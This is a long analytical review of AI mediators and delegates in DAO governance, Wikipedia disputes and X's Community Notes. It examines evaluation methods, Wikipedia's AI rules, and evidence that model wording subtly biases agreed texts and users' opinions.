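Jansen and Verdot argue that models shouldn't be judged only on how often they agree with the DAO, because accepting a bad proposal can do more harm than rejecting a good one. They therefore gave each model ten penalty points for accepting a proposal that the DAO had rejected, and one for rejecting a proposal that it had accepted. GPT-5 had the lowest penalty, 76 points, because it approved only 27 proposals. But a program that rejected everything would have done better, with 70 points. Neither agreement nor the penalty score shows that the models could tell good proposals from bad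 ones. Both also treat the DAO's decision as correct, so a model that rejected an accepted proposal because of a real flaw would be marked wrong.

DAO-AI picked the winning option in 92.5 per cent of votes, compared with 76.6 per cent for the average human voter, but most of the votes were one-sided. Capponi and colleagues separately analysed 156 contested votes, in which the winning option had at most 60 per cent of the voting power. The agent picked the winner in only 54.2 per cent of these. In contested votes between two options, it did so 58.1 per cent of the time, only a little better than a coin toss. The comparison with human voters is also misleading, because a person who often votes with the minority isn't necessarily a worse judge.

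The agent could see the votes cast so far, so Capponi and colleagues ran it again with only the information available at the start. It changed its choice on just 134 proposals, and its agreement fell slightly, to 91.7 per cent. Seeing the votes therefore wasn't the main reason for the high score. More likely, the outcomes were easy to guess from the proposals. The second run also left out forum discussion, so the test gives little sign that the agent learned much from members' arguments, which a mediator has to do.

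A better test would look at what happened after the decision. Capponi and colleagues checked whether the DAO's token price rose around the time of each vote. In three of four categories of proposal, it rose after 46 to 52 per cent of the decisions that the agent supported, and in the fourth and smallest category, after 32 per cent. The overall figure for the DAOs' actual decisions was 46 to 48 per cent, but similar results were almost inevitable because the agent usually agreed with the DAO. Where the two disagreed, the market could react only to what the DAO had done. A few days of price changes are also a poor guide to whether a security repair or a research grant was worth the money.

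Matching past results has a political effect too. In a token-weighted vote, the result may reflect a few large holders' wishes, and an agent that learned to predict it would learn to side with them. DAO-AI didn't consistently do this. In the contested votes, its choice matched 66.8 per cent of individual voters on average, but only 45.3 per cent of the voting power. A small holder might welcome that, but a DAO that chose its agents by how well they matched past results would prefer one that followed the large holders more closely than DAO-AI did.

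Researchers could test a personal agent by recording how it would vote on a new proposal, then giving its owner the same information and letting the owner vote independently. They could repeat this over many contested proposals, since agreement on easy ones shows little. They would also need to look separately at members with unusual views, because an agent could do well on average by giving everybody the most common opinion. To test a mediator, they could check whether members still endorse its text once they understand what it commits them to.

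### When AI delegates do the deliberating

Habermolt, the public website where AI delegates discuss questions for their users, shows what can happen when delegates represent absent members in the discussion as well as the vote. It isn't a DAO, and its statements don't determine where any money goes. But people use it, so it provides evidence that we can't get by replaying old votes.

A user's agent runs at regular intervals, looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user. It takes part without consulting the user, who doesn't need to know that the discussion exists. By the time of the study, 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions, about 15 each.

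Habermolt has no separate mediator, because the delegates write the group statements. A DAO that added a mediator would face the same problem if delegates supplied the opinions and judged the drafts. The Habermas Machine relies on people to write opinions, rank drafts and criticise the winning draft. If AI delegates do all three, the mediator can produce a text that every delegate endorses without any member having read it.

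Low and colleagues found signs that the delegates' opinions don't fully reflect their owners' views. They measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote on their own scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. The comparison covered only 33 interview-based opinions, and people who agree to an interview may already have more distinctive views. But in one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is", and 36 people would be very unlikely to choose the same opening words.

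Using different models or giving the agents more information didn't obviously make their opinions more varied. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, probably on a wider range of models, were just as similar, at 0.747. Agents with longer profiles of their owners didn't write more distinctive opinions either. Low and colleagues suggest that the model's default view may be replacing the information it has about the user. A mediator that read these opinions would accurately report broad agreement, although some of that agreement came from the models.

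Users could have caught such errors, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. This is worrying because revision is the main protection against a delegate that misrepresents its owner. Habermolt already sends a weekly email about an action that may need correction. When a user corrects their profile, the change affects only future opinions, and the old ones stay in every discussion the agent has joined. An agent that joins many discussions therefore leaves its owner with more to correct, even though the owner used it to save time.

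In a DAO, AI delegates' votes would also count towards the quorum, which is meant to protect absent members. The delegates could meet the quorum while those members were still absent, and the DAO would lose this protection without changing its rules.

### A treasury proposal with a mediator before the vote

An invented example shows how these problems could combine. A contractor asks a DAO for $900,000, paid entirely in advance, to maintain its software for a year. Of the twelve members who comment on the forum, five accept the request, four want to pay in instalments that depend on results, two want other firms to bid first, and one opposes any spending. The DAO asks an AI mediator to write a proposal that members can vote on.

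| Stage | Text or code |
|---|---|
| First draft | "The DAO will fund a year of maintenance, with safeguards to ensure value for money." |
| Revised draft | "The DAO will pay the contractor $900,000 in four quarterly instalments. A committee of three may stop payments if the contractor misses a target. The DAO will invite other bids before any renewal." |
| Code | One transfer of $900,000 to an account that the committee controls |

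Eleven of the twelve could accept the first draft, but only because "safeguards" might mean instalments, bids or almost anything else. The critique round helps here because the members who want bids ask whether the draft includes them, and others ask who will decide whether the contractor has done the work.

The revised draft is much clearer, and most members would probably call it a reasonable compromise. But it moves the bids from before this contract to before the next one, so the two members who wanted competition now have to wait a year. It also no longer mentions the member who opposed all spending. The mediator should list these changes beside the draft and record the remaining objections. It could also put "invite bids first" on the ballot as a separate option, so that voters could still choose it.

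The code spends the right amount but introduces another change by moving the whole sum out of the treasury at once and letting only the committee hold back an instalment. If members later lose confidence in the committee, they can't vote again to keep the money in the treasury. A simulation would only show that the transfer works as programmed, so somebody still has to compare the code with the text. A better version would release $225,000 from the treasury each quarter and let members vote to stop the remaining payments.

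Suppose the DAO requires 4 million votes in favour. Members who vote for themselves cast 2.5 million in favour and 500,000 against, which isn't enough. AI delegates then add 3 million in favour and 400,000 against, and the proposal passes with 5.5 million. More than half of the votes in favour came from members who may never have seen the text. Another 2 million came from a single investment fund that didn't comment on the forum, so the mediator never received its views. Without the fund's votes, the proposal would have failed.

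The DAO could reduce these risks with a few rules. It could freeze the text and code several days before voting, and publish the delegates' votes separately from those that members cast themselves. For large payments, the quorum could include only votes that a person had confirmed. A member's agent could also have a spending limit, above which it must show its owner the final text and wait for an answer. These rules would bring back some of the work that AI delegates are supposed to remove, and some proposals would fail because too few people replied. The rules may not be worthwhile for routine payments, but they probably are for a $900,000 payment that the DAO can't recover.

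## AI mediators in Wikipedia and similar communities

Wikipedia has too few people willing to read long arguments between strangers and help settle them. Researchers hope that language models can do some of this reading. But Wikipedia's editors have banned most generated text from articles and may strike it out in discussions, so a model can more easily help people understand a dispute than write the text that settles it.

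### Why mediation is scarce

In 2018, Jane Im, Amy Zhang and colleagues presented a study of 7,316 requests for comment (RfCs) from 2011 to 2017. *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (Zhang, 2019) reports that the team could work out how 7,087 ended. Closers formally closed 58 per cent, and editors ended another 9 per cent informally. The remaining 33 per cent went stale, meaning discussion stopped and nobody recorded an outcome.

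The researchers read 40 unclosed RfCs and found four in which agreement was so clear that a formal close seemed unnecessary. More often, the problem began with the person who opened the RfC, who might have asked a vague question or worded it to favour one side. The figures stop in 2017, so today's rate may be different.

Interviews with ten of the most frequent closers help explain the backlog. Six mentioned discussions too complicated to make sense of, and six mentioned a lack of expertise in the topic. Some closers also avoided heated disputes because the losing side would follow them to their talk pages to argue. One had closed a dispute between two large factions, and opponents later cited that decision when the closer applied for a role on Wikipedia. A good summary would make a long thread easier to read but wouldn't protect the closer from this kind of retaliation.

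The work also depends on a few people. Of the 759 editors who had closed an RfC, 57 per cent had closed only one, while the busiest had closed 352. A formally closed RfC took 46 days on average, including 17 days of waiting for a closer after the discussion had ended.

Volunteer mediators, not closers, are responsible for mediating disputes on Wikipedia. According to *I Beg to Differ* (2021), editors must first show that they have discussed the matter recently and extensively on the talk page. Mediation therefore tends to start when the thread is already long. Zhang adds that the dispute resolution noticeboard mainly handles simple disputes that volunteers can resolve quickly.

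Without a mediator, a Wikipedia dispute can go to whoever stays in the discussion longest. *Towards Insider Summarization for Mediation Instead of Moderation* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) draws on an ethnography by Dariusz Jemielniak, a researcher who also edits Wikipedia. He found that this happens when rules and sources favour neither side. The length of the thread puts off neutral editors who could break the deadlock, and editors who give up often leave Wikipedia altogether. This evidence comes from observing the community, so it doesn't show how many editors leave because of disputes.

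### What editors look for in a dispute

Cho and colleagues wanted to know what a summary must contain to help in such cases. They interviewed 14 Wikipedians, half of them administrators and most with at least five years' experience. Each participant read a real talk-page dispute while thinking aloud, wrote a summary for other editors, and then reviewed one written by a language model. The disputes were fairly mild; one was about whether French is an official language of Vatican City.

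From the interviews, Cho and colleagues identified 13 elements that mattered for understanding a dispute. But they don't recommend including them all in a summary, because some could make it less neutral.

| Advice for a summary | Elements |
|---|---|
| Always include | Editors' arguments |
| Usually include | Cited sources; how reliable they are; rule violations; who committed them; how the discussion ended |
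| Include if useful | The topic; supporting details; who enforced the rules |
| Let the reader choose | Usernames |
| Leave out | Judgements on the arguments; editors' behaviour; judgements on the outcome |

The AI summaries gave the gist of the arguments but tended to omit the elements in the second row. Participants noted that the summaries left out the policies editors had quoted and how the discussion had ended. The person who added the disputed sentence had given no source, and one administrator noticed that a summary didn't mention this. The summary of the French dispute mentioned sources but didn't explain that one of them, another language's Wikipedia, doesn't count as reliable. Such details can decide how much an argument is worth on Wikipedia, even if they look minor to an outsider.

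The researchers deliberately used a basic prompt that asked the model to identify the dispute and "be very concise", without adapting it to Wikipedia. The omissions therefore show what someone might lose by pasting a thread into a chatbot with a generic request. Listing the missing elements in the prompt would probably recover many of them.

Other gaps are harder to fill because the information isn't in the thread. All 14 participants checked who had written each comment, ten would have opened every link, and nine would have looked at editors' user pages. They wanted to know, for instance, whether somebody was new and needed a polite explanation.

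Even with the same information, experienced editors read the disputes differently. In one thread, a participant thought everybody was being civil, while another called one of the editors "mean". In the French dispute, one editor had used a second account to pose as somebody else, which Wikipedians call sock puppetry. Of the five participants who read this thread, two trusted his arguments less because of it, two didn't think it mattered much without bad intent, and one was torn. Mentioning the fake account in a summary will hurt his case with some readers, but omitting it will hide something others consider essential.

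Participants also complained that the AI summaries lost the tone of the discussion, but Cho and colleagues advise leaving out editors' behaviour. Both views are reasonable. Readers may need to know that a discussion turned hostile, but an editor described as hostile is unlikely to accept the summary as neutral. One participant suggested offering two summaries. These could be a plain account of the arguments for outsiders and a fuller one for people who know Wikipedia's rules.

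Eleven of the 14 interviewees saw some value in AI summaries, mainly for catching up on a thread or deciding whether to join it. This doesn't measure support among editors in general, because the researchers contacted 145 people, and those curious about AI were probably more likely to agree to an interview.

### From summaries to a prototype

The same team set out a broader plan in *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025). They argue that a mediator needs to understand the content of the dispute, the community's culture and the people involved. The mediator would first gather this information to explain where the dispute stands, then gather more to help the parties make progress, and repeat both steps as the discussion continued.

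The researchers describe their aim as mediation, but their prototype is a summariser that covers only part of the first step. It's a website that displays a Wikipedia discussion alongside several kinds of summary and a list of the links editors have cited.

*How Much Can AI Understand?* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2026) draws on the interviews and a study of the prototype to propose a division of labour. The software would extract information, rank it by importance, connect related points and present the result. The editor would then decide what the discussion means and explain that interpretation to others.

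Ranking already involves judgement. The team calls this "interpretive work", meaning changes to the original text based on what seems important for the final interpretation. Lightly shortening a thread involves little interpretive work, while summarising it in three key points involves a lot. The summary saves readers more time but leaves them more dependent on the software's choices.

Cho and colleagues warn that such a system may favour contributions it can easily recognise over those that matter most. On Wikipedia, an experienced editor can cite a policy by its abbreviation, while a newcomer might make the same point in a long story about one article. If the software recognised only the first as a policy argument, it would widen the advantage experienced editors already have. As safeguards, the team proposes linking each summary to the original comments and explaining why the system selected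 them. The team hasn't yet shown that the prototype shortens disputes or leads to more agreement.

### What Wikipedia's rules allow

English Wikipedia has tightened its rules on AI in stages. In August 2025, editors adopted a policy that let them nominate suspected AI-generated articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion. They later adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles. On 20 March 2026, they voted 44 to 2 to prohibit using models to generate or rewrite article content. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* links the decision to a growing number of administrative reports about AI, which were overwhelming editors.

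Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes two exceptions to Wikipedia's ban. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing if they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia. Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* mentions a fluency requirement for editors who do this.

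The first exception is narrow. One version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models allows "refinements", while the version that Boing Boing quotes allows only "basic copyedits". According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which explains the rules but isn't a policy or guideline, a model may correct punctuation or split an overlong sentence, but more fundamental rephrasing counts as rewriting.

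The ban largely prevents an AI mediator from doing its main job on articles, since finding wording that both sides can accept usually requires rephrasing. But it doesn't cover indirect help, such as criticising existing text or suggesting an outline. Two editors could ask a model which objections their compromise fails to address, then revise it themselves.

German-language Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in February 2026, with almost two-thirds of participants in favour, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The ban has exceptions for machine translation and for using AI to find errors and do research.

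According to the information page, editors shouldn't use models to generate comments in discussions, and others may strike out or collapse comments that are obviously generated. People who keep posting them may face a block or ban. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education's post about its experience in 2025, describes generative AI as prohibited in talk-page discussions. The information page is less strict, since it lets people use a model to refine the expression of their own ideas. It is less clear whether these rules allow an openly labelled AI summary of a thread. The summary isn't presented as anybody's opinion, but an editor could still object that no person wrote it.

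It's also unclear whether any rule covers AI-written closing summaries. The March guideline doesn't, because it governs article content and a closing summary is part of a discussion. The information page doesn't mention closes. Editors could argue that the norm on generated comments applies, since a close is also a post that should reflect a person's thinking, but that norm doesn't explicitly ban AI-written closes. A closer who used a model to organise their notes and then wrote the summary themselves would be less open to that objection.

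### Objections to generated comments, and possible uses

Wikipedia editors object to generated arguments mainly because they make decisions by communicating with other people. If somebody pastes a generated argument into a discussion, other editors may spend an hour answering a position that nobody holds. It is also hard to negotiate with the person who posted it, because that person may not know which points they would concede.

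Generated comments also shift work onto others. The information page describes an informal social contract in which editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. A model can produce a long reply in seconds, but somebody still has to check that the sources exist and that the reply describes the policies correctly. If persistence wins disputes, as Jemielniak found, a tool that can produce replies indefinitely could make this problem much worse.

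There is a reasonable case for more limited uses. An editor with good sources but weak English may struggle to be understood, and the information page allows them to check their grammar with a model. It recommends machine translation for longer passages but warns that both kinds of tool can change the meaning. Summaries could also bring neutral editors back into threads that have become too long to read.

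The evidence on newcomers is less encouraging. In *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 editors who had used language models in their work. Experienced editors used the models to contribute in more ways and knew how to make the output fit Wikipedia's norms. New editors relied on the models to fill gaps in their knowledge but didn't yet have the skills to assess the output, and other editors often rejected the results. The study was mainly about editing articles, but newcomers would probably have the same problem in a dispute, where they might not know whether a model had cited the right policy.

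Enforcing the rules is also difficult. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors of AI text on tasks that Wikipedia editors use models for, such as summarising an article or making a biased sentence neutral. Average accuracy was 10 to 40 per cent lower than in earlier tests, which had mostly used simple requests to write an article. The tests didn't include talk-page comments, but somebody's notes polished by a model into a comment may be just as hard to detect.

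Judging by style isn't a good alternative, because some people naturally write like a chatbot. English Wikipedia's guidance warns against rejecting articles for style alone, heise online reports. The norm for comments covers only obvious cases, which avoids some false accusations, but it will mostly catch careless or inexperienced users. An expert who edits the AI output well can go undetected.

### AI drafts and human raters on Community Notes

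Community Notes, a fact-checking programme on the social network X, gives models a more direct role. Volunteers write notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X displays a note publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Since 2025, AI programs have also been able to draft notes, but human raters still decide which ones appear.

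The rating system tries to separate broad support from the support of one large camp. In its basic form, it explains each rating as a sum:

rating = base level + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system estimates viewpoints from patterns in past ratings, so nobody has to label raters as left-wing or right-wing. Suppose eight raters have a viewpoint of +1 and two have −1, and ignore the first two terms. A partisan note with helpfulness 0.1 and viewpoint 0.6 gets 0.7 from each of the eight and −0.5 from each of the two, an average of 0.46. A neutral note with helpfulness 0.4 gets 0.4 from everybody. The partisan note has the higher average, but the system ranks the notes only by helpfulness, so the neutral one comes first.

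This standard is hard to meet. In *Supernotes* (2024), De, Bakker and colleagues report that 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note never had one displayed. They therefore used a language model to combine the existing notes on a post into many new candidates. A second model, trained on past ratings, then picked the candidate most likely to appeal to people with different viewpoints. The method closely resembles the Habermas Machine's, but it starts from volunteers' notes instead of members' opinions.

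In an experiment with 100 posts, participants preferred the resulting "Supernote" to the best existing note 75.2 per cent of the time. They also found Supernotes more helpful than ordinary AI summaries of the same notes, which suggests that selecting for broad appeal helped. But their ratings didn't determine what X displayed, so the result doesn't show how many more notes would meet X's requirements for display.

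An AI program that drafts a note from the post alone is just another contributor. A Supernote is much closer to AI mediation because it combines what members have written. Wikipedia could similarly let a model propose summaries on talk pages for editors from both sides to rate.

It would be harder to use for the article itself. If no note wins enough support, X can leave the post without one, but a Wikipedia article always has some wording, so a failed compromise usually favours the existing version. Raters on X also judge only whether a note is helpful, while the editor who closes a Wikipedia discussion has to weigh the arguments in light of policy.

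### A naming dispute

Disputes over article titles show why this difference matters. Suppose a government renamed the town of Port Alder "Port Senna" two years ago, and twelve editors are discussing whether Wikipedia should rename its article. Wikipedia's policy on titles generally favours the name that reliable English-language sources use, whether or not it is official, and gives extra weight to sources written after a name change.

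| Argument | Editors | Weight under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Port Alder is the name they have always known | 5 for the old name | Very little |
| Older atlases and histories use Port Alder | 3 for the old name | Some, but less than recent sources |
| Eleven of fourteen sources since the change use Port Senna | 3 for the new name | A lot, if the list is representative |
| Port Senna is the official name | 1 for the new name | Little on its own |

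An editor asks a chatbot to summarise the thread and gets this: "Most editors prefer Port Alder, which is familiar and well established in books. A minority favour the new official name, Port Senna."

The summary is fluent and reports the majority view correctly, but it keeps the weakest argument for the new name, drops the strongest, and doesn't mention that the books are older than the change. A closer who relied on it might find for Port Alder or declare "no consensus", since four editors out of twelve is within the rough range for that result. The old title would stay either way. A closer who read the whole thread could reasonably find for Port Senna.

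A better summary would start with the policy's question: "Which name have reliable English-language sources used since the change? Three editors cite a list of fourteen such sources, eleven of which use Port Senna. Nobody has challenged the list. Three others cite older atlases and histories that use Port Alder. Five prefer the old name because it is familiar, and one prefers the new name because it is official." Each sentence would link to the relevant comments, and the summary wouldn't say who should win.

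This version also requires more interpretation, because the model has to choose the relevant policy and begin with the question that policy raises. It could mislead the closer in a different way if the editor who compiled the list left out major newspapers that still use Port Alder. "Nobody has challenged the list" might then mean only that nobody checked it. Editors on both sides should therefore be able to correct the summary before the closer reads it, and the closer should still open the sources.

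## How the model's phrasing biases what a group agrees

The chatbot's summary of the Port Alder dispute was misleading because it left out the best argument for the new name. But a mediator's text can favour one side even if every sentence is accurate and every member would accept the text. Wording bias is a consistent tilt in an agreed text that comes from the model rather than the members' views. One oddly phrased draft could be chance, so to show wording bias, researchers would have to collect many drafts and find that they lean the same way more often than the members' opinions justify.

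### Forms of wording bias

Suppose a DAO is discussing a $60,000 security audit of its software. A mediator could turn the same opinions into quite different texts:

| Form of bias | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "The DAO will pay for an audit." | "The DAO will pay for an audit. Two members wanted a second bid first." |
| Framing | "The DAO will protect its treasury with an audit." | "The DAO will spend $60,000 on an audit." |
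| Order | "An audit could prevent a theft, although it is expensive." | "An audit is expensive, although it could prevent a theft." |
| Firmness | "The DAO will fund the audit this quarter." | "The DAO will fund the audit when finances allow." |
| Lean towards approval | Options: approve, or approve with changes | Options: approve, approve with changes, or reject |

Omissions are hard to spot because a reader has to know what is missing. The two members who wanted a second bid would probably notice one, but a token holder who hadn't read the thread would not. Framing and order are visible on the page, and they affect what a hurried reader remembers.

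How firmly the model words an agreement matters most in a DAO, because it changes what the organisation has to do. On Wikipedia, it affects how certain a claim sounds. A model could write up the same talk-page compromise as "historians agree" or "some historians have suggested". The model's wording can also lean towards approval by making "yes" the easy answer, for instance when the model asks only how the group should go ahead and not whether it should.

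### Several texts would pass

The main argument that wording bias affects decisions has four premises:

1. On many questions, a group would accept any of several texts.
2. The mediator chooses which of them the members see.
3. Members rarely compare that text with the drafts they don't see.
4. The mediator's choices follow habits of its own, such as a preference for cautious phrasing.

If all four are true, the model's habits settle part of the outcome, even though the members freely approved it.

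The two drafts in the "firmness" row show how this could happen. Suppose seven members vote with equal weight, and four would rather fund the audit this quarter while three would rather wait until finances allow. All seven prefer either plan to having no audit. Either draft then passes 7–0 if the mediator offers it alone, but if the mediator offers both, "this quarter" wins 4–3. The vaguer draft can therefore pass unanimously even though most members would have chosen the other one.

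"This quarter" sets a deadline for the audit, while "when finances allow" leaves someone, most likely whoever manages the treasury, to judge when the DAO can afford it. Under the second wording, a year might pass without an audit and nobody would have broken the agreement.

Now suppose a model given these opinions writes the vaguer version nine times out of ten. If a hundred DAOs with the same split each ask it for a single draft, about 90 will get a text without a deadline. Generating more drafts helps. If the drafts are independent, the chance that none of 16 mentions the quarter is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 per cent. For 64 drafts, the number the Habermas Machine generates for each ballot, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. But if the model mentions the quarter just once in a hundred drafts, the chance that all 64 omit it, leaving members unable to vote for a draft that includes it, is 0.99⁶⁴,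 or about 53 per cent.

The premises hold better in some settings than in others. The third holds best when somebody pastes a thread into a chatbot and posts the reply. It holds less well for the Habermas Machine, where members rank four statements and criticise the winner, so a member who wants a deadline can ask for one. The first premise may fail in a bitter dispute where members would accept hardly any text. The model's wording can vary most when members agree on the general aim but haven't thought much about the details.

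Members' power to vote down a text also limits the bias, but they may accept a wide range of texts. If everyone would accept a grant between $80,000 and $120,000, a model that tends to pick higher figures could cost the DAO up to $40,000 extra.

Human drafters have habits too, and theirs may be more obvious. Tessler and colleagues report that outside raters in the Habermas Machine experiments thought the human mediators' statements were more likely than the machine's to represent the writer's own opinion. But members usually know who a human drafter is and can allow for that person's interests. Different people also lean in different directions, so their biases partly cancel out across many disputes, while a popular model's biases would add up.

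### The Habermas Machine's slant test

Every group in the virtual citizens' assembly discussed the same nine questions, so Tessler and colleagues could check whether opinions shifted in the same direction across groups that had no contact. In an exploratory analysis, they found some evidence of this on five of the nine questions. The share of participants who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The evidence was weaker for the other three shifts, towards encouraging national pride, raising the minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions. Opinions on Brexit didn't move.

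One possible explanation is that some arguments are persuasive wherever people discuss them. Another is that the machine pushed every group the same way. To test the second, the researchers used a model that converts texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they drew a line between the embeddings of two short opposing statements, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes" and its opposite. They could then place every opinion and group statement along this line.

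Each group's bias score was the share of its statements that fell on the "agree" side of its members' median opinion. If slanted statements had caused the shifts, groups with higher scores should have had more members who changed their view to "agree". The relationship was positive but weak (slope b = 0.11, P = 0.152). If there were no real relationship, a slope at least this far from zero would still turn up about 15 per cent of the time. Researchers usually want less than 5 per cent before they rule out chance.

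The result is reasonable evidence against a crude slant, in which the machine pushed groups towards saying yes, but it doesn't rule out an effect. With a standard error of 0.07, the data are compatible with anything from no relationship to one about twice as strong as the estimate. The measure was also noisy, which makes a real relationship harder to detect. The position of people's written opinions on the line accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation in how strongly they had said they agreed.

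A bigger limitation is that the line runs only from "agree" to "disagree". Both audit drafts are on the "agree" side, so a test of this kind could give them nearly the same score. The slant test uses only a text's position on the line, which the method separates from everything else in the text's embedding. Deadlines, conditions and the choice of who decides would mostly fall into the part that the test doesn't use. In a later paper, Tessler and colleagues themselves call the embedding measure imperfect, because common ground often involves a new framing and not just a point between the original opinions.

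The test also compares groups with one another, so it would detect little if the machine tilted every group's statements by the same amount. And it measures changes in people's opinions, whereas wording bias is a property of the text. A DAO that adopts "when finances allow" will delay its audit even if the draft changed no one's mind.

Researchers could test this more directly by generating hundreds of drafts from the same set of opinions and counting how many contain a deadline, an amount, a named person or an escape clause. They could then ask the members which of these they had wanted.

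### What writing assistants do to opinions

Research on writing assistants provides better evidence about phrasing, although it concerns individuals, not groups. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an assistant set up to argue for one side. These people were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*). Their own opinions also shifted, according to a survey they took afterwards.

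A study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 found a similar effect for autocomplete suggestions. The study covered issues including the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should be allowed to vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants generally didn't think the suggestions were biased or notice that their views had changed. Warning them beforehand or afterwards didn't help, Scientific American reports.

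Both studies show that people absorb a slant from text they are helping to write, but because the researchers built in the bias on purpose, they don't show that an ordinary model has one. The most relevant experiment on that question is in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,501 people in the UK each gave their views on three political proposals, first as a rating, then as bullet points and finally as a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote another paragraph from one of these, which the person could edit until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might be involved.

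The AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic on a scale from 0 to 100. The writers also seemed slightly less angry. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded relatively unconfident seemed about 18 points more confident with AI, while those who already sounded confident gained less than 3. Distortion was greatest when the model had only a rating or bullet points, but it remained when the model rewrote a full paragraph.

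These results support the fourth premise, that models have habits of their own. They also point to a problem before mediation begins. If members use chatbots to write their forum posts, the posts a mediator reads will sound firmer than the members' own opinions. The mediator might then treat several people's mild preference for the audit as solid support.

The third premise, that members don't look for alternatives, also has some support. Writers changed only 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs, usually slightly, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63 per cent of cases. Yet the AI made them seem more extreme, and most of them disliked the idea of it doing that. A person's approval of a text is therefore fairly weak evidence that it matches their view. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people might read more carefully if their own money or reputation were at stake. A large token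 holder could thus be harder to mislead than a paid participant.

The phrasing also affected readers. In a follow-up experiment with 7,996 people, the AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the human ones did. The difference was 2.9 points for the paragraphs that AI had distorted most and was not significant for those it had distorted least.

A second study seems to contradict the finding about extremity. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Extensive use of the chatbot was associated with nearly 70 per cent more essays that took no side. But participants chose how much to use it, so those without a clear opinion may have relied on it more.

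The two results are compatible if models strengthen a position they are given but become noncommittal when they have to find one. In the first study, the writer had already taken a side, while in the second, heavy users could let the chatbot choose one. A mediator does some of both, because it is given clear opinions but has to find a position among them when they conflict. We therefore can't predict from these studies whether its drafts would be too firm or too vague, and the answer may depend on how divided the group is.

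Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. All three models changed the essays more than human revisers did and moved them in the same direction, while the human revisions went in various directions. Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a model could change the meaning. One grammar edit changed a student's claim that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. It also dropped "perhaps" from the student's conclusion that America isn't ready for the cars.

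Members of a DAO or wiki may approve a text and then ask a model to polish it. Those edits could change a commitment the members spent weeks negotiating.

### Rewriting for neutrality

Wikipedia offers a stricter test, because its editors have a written policy on neutrality and a long record of corrections. If models could apply that policy as editors do, a wiki could use them to remove biased wording, including the models' own. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) examines general-purpose models without special training and finds that they sometimes apply the policy correctly and sometimes misapply it.

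The earlier research it reviews shows how difficult the task is. In one study, people tried to find the one word in each sentence that editors had objected to as biased. They succeeded 37 per cent of the time, and a computer program did so 34 per cent of the time. A later system, trained on editors' corrections, produced the same rewrite as the editors in 46 per cent of cases.

A biased sentence may have several neutral versions, so a rewrite that differs from the editor's isn't necessarily worse. But the model then has to choose between them, as in the argument about acceptable texts. The low human score also gives reason to doubt that members will catch biased wording by reading a draft carefully. The people tested knew that a biased word was there, but they usually picked the wrong word.

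I found no later study that tests current models on these norms.

### Why DAO votes lean towards approval

DAO votes already favour approval without any help from an AI mediator. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier (2026), in *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*, analysed 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on Snapshot from 2020 to 2023. They estimated how much more of the voting power an option received if it had one of three features:

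| Feature of the option | Extra share of the voting power |
|---|---|
| The proposal's author voted for it | 58.8 percentage points |
| It approves the proposal | 27.1 percentage points |
| It comes first on the ballot, not second | 7.7 percentage points |

These figures describe how token holders voted, not language models. Balietti and colleagues used language models to label each option as approving, rejecting, abstaining or something else, to check the results of a keyword search.

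The models also classified whether a proposal's text seemed to encourage a particular vote. Depending on the model, they found no such cue in 53 to 73 per cent of the proposals. When they did find one, it favoured approval at least 99.8 per cent of the time, which is unsurprising because people generally write proposals they want to pass. This figure describes how the models classified the texts, so it isn't evidence that a language model would vote yes.

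The 27.1-point figure also does not measure the effect of persuasive wording. DAOs often discuss proposals and drop the weak ones before a formal vote, so those that remain are likely to be popular. The approval advantage shrinks to 7.7 points among proposals on which the author voted. The author's own tokens account for about a third of the much larger advantage for the author's choice. Other voters may defer to the author or follow an early vote, but the author may also have picked an option that was popular anyway.

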